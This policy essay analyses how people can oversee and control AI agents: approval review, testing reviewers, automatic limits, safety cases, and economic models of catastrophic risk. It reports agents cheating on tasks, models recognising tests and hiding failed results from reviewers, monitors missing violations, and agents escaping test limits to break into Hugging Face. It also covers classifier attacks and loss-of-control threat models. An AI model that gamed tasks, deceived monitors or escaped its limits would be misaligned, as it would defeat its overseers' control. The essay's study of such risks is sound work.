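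Appeals probably work better than routine approval, because the applicant points to the suspected mistake and supplies missing facts, and the reviewer looks at one case instead of hundreds. But an appeal comes after the harm, so it can help someone who was refused a loan but can't undo the leak of a medical record. It also helps only people who know about the decision and have the time to contest it.

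The accountability argument works only if the person who answers for a decision had some control over it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human should not be a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. A rule could instead place responsibility on the managers who choose the system and set the reviewers' workload, and hold reviewers responsible only for mistakes they had a fair chance to catch.

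### Reviewing only what cannot be undone

Limiting review to irreversible actions makes better use of a person's attention. Suppose 50 of the agent's 1,000 actions are irreversible, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones. A reviewer who reads only those 50 is more likely to stay alert.

| | Actions reviewed | Harms stopped | Harms missed | Useful actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewer, all actions | 1,000 | 4 | 1 | About 20 |
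| Tired reviewer, all actions | 1,000 | 2 | 3 | About 20 |
| Alert reviewer, irreversible actions only | 50 | 3.2 on average | 1.8 on average | About 1 |

She stops more harms than the tired reviewer and blocks almost nothing useful. One of the harms she misses can be reversed later.

Companies already use versions of this design. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that users can let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Singapore's voluntary framework recommends human approval for irreversible steps. Classifying actions correctly is difficult, since a harmless-looking script may delete files. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that approval prompts show whether the user can undo an action. This would help only if the agent platform can determine this reliably.

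Reviewers may also need to see the combined effect of an agent's actions. An agent could have permission to read a customer list and to upload files, but not to publish customers' details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests four screens designed for such cases, with 80 volunteers each making 12 decisions on one screen. Two of the screens contain the same facts, one in chronological order and the other organised around their combined consequences. Comparing these two shows whether presentation alone changes what people approve, evidence a regulator would need before prescribing a screen.

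### Testing the overseers

An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch dangerous actions by planting harmless imitations among the actions they review. Airports test baggage screeners this way by sometimes adding a fake weapon to the X-ray image. Anthropic used the same method in its study, where approving the fake command never ran anything dangerous.

A fairly small test can distinguish good reviewers from poor ones. Suppose a reviewer must catch at least 13 of 20 planted harmful actions. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% passes about 97% of the time, while one whose rate is 40% passes about 2% of the time. If only 5 in 1,000 real actions are harmful, it would take about 4,000 of them to include 20 harmful ones. Planted actions also give a bored reviewer something to find. They should be spread over the working day, because a test at nine in the morning would miss the effect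 of fatigue.

Training is a weaker safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching overseers to recognise fatigue, rotating them and adding pauses that make them think. But Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. In experiments, results have improved when people were asked to make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. A recruiter reading a few applications could do this, but it would hardly be practical for someone approving hundreds of commands.

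### Automatic limits

Automatic limits don't depend on anyone's attention. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that screening that adapts to risk was the only approach claimed to offer both high security and few interruptions, and that no commercial product used it. Claude Code's auto mode, which is close to this kind of screening, has since become a default.

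Some evidence from real use supports it. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose auto mode may do different work, so auto mode's check may not have caused the whole difference.

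Automatic checks also have weaknesses. An attacker who finds a flaw in a classifier can exploit it against every user, whereas a person who misses a dangerous command affects one session. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode in a two-week trial. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm tried 720 times to hijack Claude models in auto mode through malicious instructions in content they read, and every attempt failed. The software developer Simon Willison, who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved that problem.

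Users can also write the limits themselves, for example by allowing an agent to edit only one folder. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. It measures both how much overreach each method blocks and how much of the assigned work the agent completes, so a method can't score well by blocking everything. But users' own rules are often far too broad. By June 2026, about 48% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created rules that let the agent run essentially any code.

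### A duty to prove that oversight works

Green would make government agencies show that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Agencies would test the oversight with ordinary people, then with the professionals who will use the algorithm, and publish the results for public approval. After adoption, they would keep monitoring how people use the algorithm, including whether they override it differently for different racial groups. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

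Governments have tried parts of this. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council bases its decision on public reports about the technology's uses and effects. Some American agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for overriding an algorithm. But Green found no policy that required testing people and the algorithm together before adoption. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what overseers must be able to do but doesn't require a trial to show that they do it. The Act's regulatory sandboxes would suit such a trial.

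A useful trial would compare the AI alone, the person alone and the two together, and count severe errors separately from minor ones. Running its own trial would cost a small company a lot. The provider could test the product once for all its customers, but a reviewer with 20 cases a day may perform much better than one with 500, so each customer would still have to check its own workload.

The results might also favour less human involvement. If a person makes an accurate algorithm worse at a routine task, Green's approach would leave the decision mainly to the algorithm. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs individual judgment, people should decide without it. A regulator that requires proof of effective oversight must therefore be prepared to let some systems work without a reviewer and to refuse others that no reviewer can make safe.

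## Can controllability be shown before release?

Licences and compulsory safety tests rest on the assumption that a developer can show in advance that people will be able to stop, override, redirect or restrict a system while it runs. The evidence could come from testing the system's behaviour, examining the model's internals, limiting its surroundings, or a written argument that combines all three. Such evidence can show that a stop mechanism in today's products works under ordinary conditions. Nobody has yet found a way to show that a much more capable agent would stay controllable if it worked against its controllers.

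### Behavioural tests

A simple way to test a stop command is to give an agent a long task, order it to stop halfway and see whether it does. One failure proves that the command is unreliable, but successes are less conclusive. If the agent stops in all of 1,000 trials, its failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but a product that receives 100,000 stop commands a day could still ignore up to 300 of them. This limit also applies only to situations like those in the trials.

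Current agents are far from reliably controllable. In ControlBench, a set of tests by Li and colleagues, agents often kept pursuing an explicitly forbidden goal, and add-on safeguards helped only a little.

Tests are good at finding faults that nobody is hiding. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of OpenAI's model in the three weeks before its release on 17 November. The American government is allowed more time for its own voluntary review. With the outer filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, unlike previous models. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if the filters failed. The group was testing for misuse, but the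 same procedure could uncover a faulty stop command.

Tests work much less well if the model recognises them. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs in an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that future experiments "will tell us almost nothing new" about how models would behave if people did not constrain them.

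The value of a clean result depends on what share of dangerous models the test would expose. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would resist control if it could, and the model passes a test that all harmless models pass. The regulator's estimate should fall to about 11% if the test exposes half of the dangerous models, but only to about 18% if it exposes one in ten. The OpenAI researcher is therefore right if models usually recognise tests and behave better because of it. The 85% figure establishes only that recognition occurs. Testers could compare those runs with the other 15% to see whether behaviour differs, though the scenarios that aroused no suspicion may also have offered less temptation.

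The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks developers can get around part of this problem. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he distinguishes safe situations from those in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. Developers can study a model only in the safe situations, so they must rule out that it is faking good behaviour there and understand how models generalise well enough to expect the good behaviour to carry over to the others. A convincing test programme would have to do both, which researchers have not yet achieved.

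### How often agents cheat

In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
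| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The range is wide enough to matter to anyone choosing an agent, and the two Google models show that a developer's name is a poor guide. But these figures measure trustworthiness, and how often an agent cheats doesn't establish whether it will halt when someone tells it to.

Other scenarios could give different rates, and one overall percentage can hide the difference between harmless shortcuts and serious deception. The model with the best score also suspected a test in 85% of AISI's runs. Its 0.8% cheating rate may partly reflect an ability to detect tests, although AISI and Gray Swan ran different ones. Even if the rate is accurate, an agent that completes 10,000 tasks would cheat in about 80 of them.

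### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it works, and look for patterns that correspond to a suspicion of being tested or an intention to deceive. This could reveal something the model's behaviour conceals. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model then misbehaved more in some tests.

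A regulator could use this method to judge whether a good test result is genuine, but not to certify a model. Researchers understand only part of what happens inside a large model, so failing to find a pattern for deception does not show that none exists. Li and colleagues add that adjusting a model's internals changes what it is likely to do, "not what the deployed system must do" when someone intervenes. Inspection, too, therefore mostly provides evidence about trustworthiness.

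### Limits in the surroundings

A developer can restrict what an agent can reach, whatever the agent's goals. It can run the agent without a network connection, give it an account that cannot delete anything, or put the power switch outside its reach. Li and colleagues propose a separate control layer that checks each action against current orders before the action takes effect, so a stop order would hold even if the agent ignored it. Engineers can inspect and attack such a layer without working out the model's goals, so it provides the most direct evidence of controllability.

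Evidence from testing before release applies only to the environments that the engineers tested. Customers set up their own, and many of Claude Code's users have written rules that let the agent run nearly any code. A developer can show that a model is controllable inside a particular product, but not in every environment where someone might install it.

The evidence also goes out of date as models get better at breaking into networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. No security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, so a well-defended network might have kept it out. But the result makes it hard to argue that a limit is safe on the grounds that the agent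 lacks the skill to get past it.

AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that this length had been doubling every eight months, that by February it was doubling in under five, and that the strongest models since then have improved even faster. If the length doubles every five months, it grows about fivefold in a year. A containment test from last year was therefore run on much weaker models, so any certificate based on it should expire quickly.

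### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation to find answers to their assignment. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah, adds that they had escaped the test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board.

OpenAI evidently believed its limits would hold, since it relied on them to keep a hacking exercise away from real companies. But executives reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings, so some people at the company may have been less confident.

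The agents were pursuing a good result and escaped because the limits were in the way. This required no wish for freedom, so a test for rebellious motives might have missed it. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar failures, and AISI has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour during its own cyber testing.

In Britain, Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and how confident the government was in developers' testing before release. That autumn, Narayan still doubted that an AI bill was needed. In the United States, six companies promised in the September accord to stop their models from hacking in unintended ways, and the Federal Trade Commission sought documents on safety incidents. China's standards committee cited such break-ins as a reason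 to doubt safety tests. None of these responses required a developer to prove, before running the next exercise, that its limits would hold.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also began testing new models for this behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test done before that model's release in September. Other language models simulated the entire environment, so the agent could not harm anyone. To see what the agent would attempt, AISI switched off the filters that would normally block attacks. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

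OpenAI had reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right if the tests covered different situations. But if a regulator had seen only one result, its conclusion about which model was safer would have depended on which result it saw.

### A structured safety argument

Regulators of nuclear plants and railways often require a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments that an AI developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the system can be trusted even though it could do harm, or that other AI systems that have earned trust judge it to be safe. The first argument gets weaker as models improve, and the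 last requires the developer to show that the other AI systems can be trusted.

A safety case is most useful for exposing hidden assumptions. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance per year that its agent will try to escape. It also estimates that an agent that tries has a 5% chance of getting past the limits, that the monitors then have a 10% chance of missing it, and that the emergency shutdown has a 2% chance of failing. Multiplying these estimates gives one expected escape in a million years.

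The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. An agent that can get past the limits may also be able to disable the monitors and the shutdown. If it always can, the chance is 1% of 5%, or one in 2,000 per year, which is 500 times higher. A reviewer can see the assumption of independence in the argument and ask for evidence, but would not see it in a list of test scores. In a safety case for its July exercise, OpenAI would probably have had to claim that its agents could communicate only through permitted channels, and someone could have asked how it knew this.

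A safety case cannot be stronger than its evidence, and a developer can write a persuasive one for an unsafe system, so outsiders need time to challenge it before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) contains much of what a safety case would need, including sections on the model's capabilities, threat models, safeguards and use inside the company, but OpenAI published it on the day of release.

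### The AI Security Institute's letter

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, described the state of the evidence to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. AISI published their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the next day at Burnham's request.

Faisal quotes them as writing that there are "no known methods" to guarantee that a model will always do what its developer wants. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

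The statement about known methods is mainly about trustworthiness. People can still stop a model that sometimes acts against its developer's intentions, if the stop mechanism does not depend on the model. The statement about more capable systems also covers security techniques, so it applies to controllability. The claim is that evidence is missing, not that the techniques will fail. A licensing authority could still refuse a much more capable system on that basis, because under a licence the developer has to supply the proof.

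De Zoete and Burnikell also warned that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

De Zoete and Burnikell fear that AI development could speed up while people's ability to monitor the systems weakens, which would leave less time to assess each new model. They "remain highly uncertain", but believe that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI has tested more unreleased models than almost any other body outside the companies, so its judgment about the limits of testing deserves considerable weight. Its forecast of how fast capabilities will advance is less certain, as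 they acknowledge.

### What the research shows so far

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in real use. The paper defined loss of control more broadly than Bengio and colleagues did, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, but it concentrated on systems that resist correction.

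| Judgment | Properties |
|---|---|
| Weakly plausible | Strategic deception, gaming the measure of success, self-preservation, persuasion, agency, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations |
| Speculative, because the studies conflict | Copying itself without help |
| Weakly implausible | Awareness of its own situation |

They judged loss of control as a whole to be "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The evidence was weak mainly because the experiments were artificial, and no study gave strong reason to expect the same behaviour in real use.

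Uuk and colleagues stress that weak findings today do not refute the theory that agents with almost any goal will tend to acquire resources and resist interference. The theory may apply only to systems more capable than those studied, and the studies might have missed such behaviour anyway. This reasoning is sound, since failing to find a danger is weak evidence of its absence if the experiment would probably have missed it. But it does not make the theory more likely to be true, and a regulator still needs to know what result would count against it.

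That result may be hard to get. Responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because doing so would require giving an agent a real chance to escape. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk. Three of these six reviewers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building AGI, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

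The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so parts of it are already out of date. It found situational awareness weakly implausible, yet GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in most of AISI's runs. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, but it is the part that most reduces the value of tests.

### Hold systems back or release them in stages?

Some people conclude that developers should not release, or even build, systems they cannot show to be controllable. The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argues that Britain must prepare for the possibility that even the creators of the most advanced systems cannot reliably control them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a slower pace, and his latest essay on pacing the frontier sets out what legislation should include (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #197*). The OpenAI researcher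 replies that pacing alone will not adequately limit the long-term risk, because models will increasingly seem aligned when they are not. Extra months of testing would help only if the tests could still detect this misalignment.

Others would release systems in stages and monitor them. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) call hard guarantees from the technology "practically impossible" and want guardrails on how people use it. They draw on their experience building a group of agents that estimate what shares are worth. A bad valuation does limited damage and people can correct it, so this experience is relevant to most business software but much less to an agent that might break out of its test environment.

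Releasing an agent in stages also produces evidence that a laboratory can't. To show with 95% confidence that an agent ignores a restriction in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs about 300,000 tasks without a failure. A thousand early users who each assign 30 tasks a day would reach that number in ten days. The developer could then give the agent more users and wider permissions, and reverse these changes if failures became more common.

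Showing controllability before release depends on monitors that notice failures. Faisal reports that in AISI's evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When it acted as a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts, and in 51% when the transcripts included written reasoning. OpenAI had found that reading a model's reasoning usually helps a monitor, but here the reasoning may have made the violations look justified. Uuk and colleagues consider monitoring necessary but insufficient, because it may be too late to detect or correct the most severe failures.

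Better measurement would help settle the disagreement, and Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, call the need for it urgent. The case for holding systems back would become much stronger if models that passed every test behaved far worse when cues suggested that nobody was watching, or disabled their monitors in real use, because each stage of a release would then start from a false picture of the model. Staged release would look better if failure rates at one stage reliably predicted those at the next, and if monitors kept catching deliberately planted violations as models improved.

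The known incidents of 2026 give some support for releasing current models in stages, because people regained control and could study what had gone wrong, but little for releasing a system far more capable than any its monitors have handled. The Hugging Face incident began during a test, so the stages would have to start inside the company, with limits on what an agent can reach while its developers are still learning what it can do.

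## How much catastrophic risk can a benefit justify?

A regulator who approves a highly capable AI system without proof that it can be controlled accepts some chance of catastrophe. The acceptable chance depends on the regulator's decision rule, and common rules differ in how they handle unknown probabilities.

Suppose an AI system for running power grids would bring benefits worth $5 billion a year, but could cause an accident that kills 10,000 people. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so the deaths would count as a cost of $100 billion. A regulator who compares expected costs and benefits would approve the system if the yearly chance of an accident is below 5%. If nobody knows the chance, the regulator can still work out this break-even figure and ask whether the true chance could plausibly be higher. The regulator would approve the system if expert estimates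 run from 0.001% to 0.1%, but estimates from 1% to 20% would leave the question open because they fall on both sides of 5%.

A fixed limit applies whatever the benefit. The regulator might allow at most one accident in 100,000 years, much as the Future of Life Institute would cap the risk of major harm for its middle tier. This stops anyone from trading lives for a large enough profit. It would also rule out a system that saved a hundred lives a year but had a one in 50,000 risk of an accident each year, although the expected loss is only one life every five years. If the risk is unknown, the developer can't show that the system meets the limit. Showing this from operating experience alone would take about 300,000 years without an accident, so the limit amounts to a ban unless the regulator accepts calculations instead.

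British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". They must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and cuts the chance of the accident from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. It prevents an expected $50 million of damage, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a British regulator might still require it. The rule is still partly usable when probabilities are unknown, because a company can follow established good practice without calculating anything. But frontier AI has little established practice, and the rule is more useful for deciding how carefully to run a system than whether to allow it.

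The precautionary principle is meant for cases where the probability of harm is unknown. Its mild form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Its strong form prohibits an activity until those who want to pursue it have shown that it is safe. The strong form gives no guidance when refusal is dangerous too. If the blocked system might have stopped a pandemic, the rule forbids both approving and refusing it, so the regulator still has to judge which disaster is more likely.

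### How the FDA weighs benefit

The FDA, the American drug regulator, also reviews high-risk medical devices, and it weighs their benefit openly. The law requires it to weigh a device's probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness when deciding whether there is a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (FDA, 2019) explains how reviewers do this. They consider the type, size, likelihood and duration of each benefit, and the severity, likelihood and duration of each harm. They also consider how certain the evidence is, what other treatments exist and how much risk patients are willing to take.

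One hypothetical case in the guidance is an implant for patients with a severe chronic illness that no other treatment has helped. Of every 1,000 patients, about 750 would benefit substantially and 10 would die from the surgery. Fewer than 3% would suffer other harm from the device. The trial lasted only a year, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The FDA would probably approve the implant, because most patients said they would take the risk, specially trained surgeons could reduce it, and there are few if any alternatives. The FDA does not combine these considerations into a single number. If there were a good alternative treatment, 10 deaths per 1,000 patients might well be too many.

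The FDA can accept more uncertainty for a new technology that addresses an unmet need, and it can require further studies after approval. But it weighs "probable" risks and benefits, which generally excludes theoretical ones, since they lack valid scientific evidence. A permanent loss of control has never happened, so it might count for very little under this test. The manufacturer must still provide positive evidence of safety, though, and the agency may consider weaker information when it asks whether a device's safety is questionable.

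Most AI devices have not been through this weighing. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of authorised devices at about 1,450. The FDA cleared most of them because they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The agency had apparently not authorised any device based on generative AI.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should assess medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a scheme with two scales. One runs from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other measures the harm from a wrong output. Prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection would rank lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment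 for a stroke, even with the same supervision.

The FDA would test the devices somewhat as medical boards test doctors, with benchmark exams followed by evidence of clinical performance. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmarks and doctors' checks on samples of real cases. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the paper is not draft guidance and that it leaves open whether the FDA would need new powers from Congress.

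Accepting more uncertainty makes sense only where, as with most drugs, the FDA can withdraw a product before it has done much harm.

### A gamble with everyone's life

Economists have tried to estimate the largest risk worth taking. Suppose a technology permanently multiplies everyone's consumption by k, but has a probability p of killing everyone at once. To compare the gain with the risk, we need to value a year of life. If a life with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about 6 times the $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

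Set the value of being dead at 0 and of living at today's consumption at 6. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − p) × (value of life at the new consumption) > 6

so the largest acceptable risk is

p = 1 − 6 / (value of life at the new consumption)

The largest acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, and multiplying consumption by k raises the total from 6 to 6 + ln k. Doubling consumption gives 6 + 0.69 = 6.69, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.69, or about 10%. A tenfold rise gives 6 + 2.30 = 8.30, which justifies a risk of about 28%.

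With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The new value is 7 − 1/k, which is 6 when k is 1 and never reaches 7. Doubling consumption raises the value to 6.5 and justifies a risk of about 8%. A tenfold rise brings it to 6.9 and justifies about 13%. Even unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

| Consumption | Largest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Largest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
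|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 10% | 8% |
| Rises tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Rises 55-fold | 40% | 14% |
| Rises without limit | Approaches 100% | 14% |

The value of life matters about as much. If being alive were worth 12 instead of 6, a doubling would justify a risk of about 5% with logarithmic utility and 4% with a risk aversion of 2.

### Jones's "A.I. Dilemma"

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) built two models on this reasoning. In the first, people choose how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. All the growth and risk from those years arrive at once, and the survivors keep the same consumption forever.

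If each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction, and a year of life is worth 6 times annual consumption, the expected loss is 6% of consumption, so people should keep using AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. They should stop when it is worth 10 times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. With logarithmic utility, they reach that point after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, they reach it after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

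If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's loss of 12% already exceeds its gain of 10%, so people should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", yet the difference between them determines whether people should run AI for 40 years or not at all. Even the one-in-three gamble raises expected well-being only from 6 to about 6.7, or to about 6.1 with a risk aversion of 2.

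In the second model, the extinction risk comes once, when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and people would have a 1% chance of dying each year. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10% and if it makes consumption infinite immediately, in each case with and without halving the death rate.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
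|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption justifies a 7% risk here. This is half the 14% in the simpler calculation, because ordinary growth would eventually have provided half the gain. Jones finds the logarithmic results unappealing because they imply accepting any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. That is a good reason to give more weight to the lower rows.

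Longer lives change the answer because they do not lose value as people get richer. A second century of life may be worth as much as the first, unlike a second car. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and the chance of dying adds another 1%, so a steady benefit of 1 a year is worth 1/0.02, or 50. If the death rate halves, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. People could accept a 25% risk of extinction for this alone, since 75% of 67 is 50. Faster growth raises the acceptable risk by only a few more percentage points.

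These high figures assume that people can have the longer lives only by taking the risk. The FDA would ask about alternative treatments, and an AI regulator should too. If safer, specialised medical AI could also halve the death rate, general AI would add only faster growth, and the largest acceptable risk under Jones's formula would fall from 29% to about 4%. The result therefore depends more on how much general systems would add to specialised ones than on almost anything else in the calculation. Halving the death rate is also an ambitious assumption, as it would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

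The benefits may also arrive later than the risks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth depends on automating nearly all the steps in production, because the slowest ones hold back the rest. An attacker can cause harm by breaking just one step, for example by hacking the financial system. If consumption doubles only after 30 years but the risk comes now, discounting at 2% a year shrinks the gain by almost half. With logarithmic utility, the largest acceptable risk then falls from 10% to 6%.

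### Paying to reduce the risk

A regulator can also spend money to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much reducing the risk would be worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person.

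How much to spend depends on how much risk the spending removes. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's national output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output, or about $13,000 per American, every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

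Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of output in response to covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

The weakest assumption is that money can buy safety at this rate. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction, and there may not be enough capable researchers to spend it on. But the same reasoning applies to control requirements that give up some of AI's benefits, which are justified only if they lower the risk. A requirement that lowered the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $10,000 per American, so it could block or delay a lot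 of useful AI and still be worthwhile.

People may also fail to spend the money in time. In some economic models, risk rises with growth at first, then falls as people notice the danger and spend more on safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that this fall may not happen if the goals of a very powerful AI become fixed before people realise that growth itself is adding to the risk.

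### Waiting to learn

So far the risk has been a known number. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study what to do when society can learn about the risk over time.

In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, so they suffer the damage permanently. Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being the disastrous kind, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

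The best plan is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in others as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster's yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors could not switch back. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. Solving their equation shows that no sector should switch for about 18 years, and only 29% should have done so after 30 years.

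If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years. A more powerful technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and permanent damage grows along with the technology. Discounted at 4% a year, damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% has a total value of about 71. If it grows by 3.8%, the total is 500. The result is so extreme partly because 3.8% is very close to the 4% discount rate, which is a weakness of the example. If damages are small, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

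The long wait also depends on the new technology starting out no better than the old. If it were 20% better from the start and improved by 2.6% a year, the first sectors should switch after about 3 years and the last after about 35. That is still far slower than China's adoption target for 2030.

In the model, companies switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this by charging each sector for the expected damage it ignores. In a sector where the company ignores yearly damage equal to its whole output, the numbers above give an initial tax of about 36% of output. If officials can't set a separate tax for each sector, they can keep the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a certain date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, though it involves no supervised trial. They think their results support the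 EU's practice of regulating high-risk uses more strictly.

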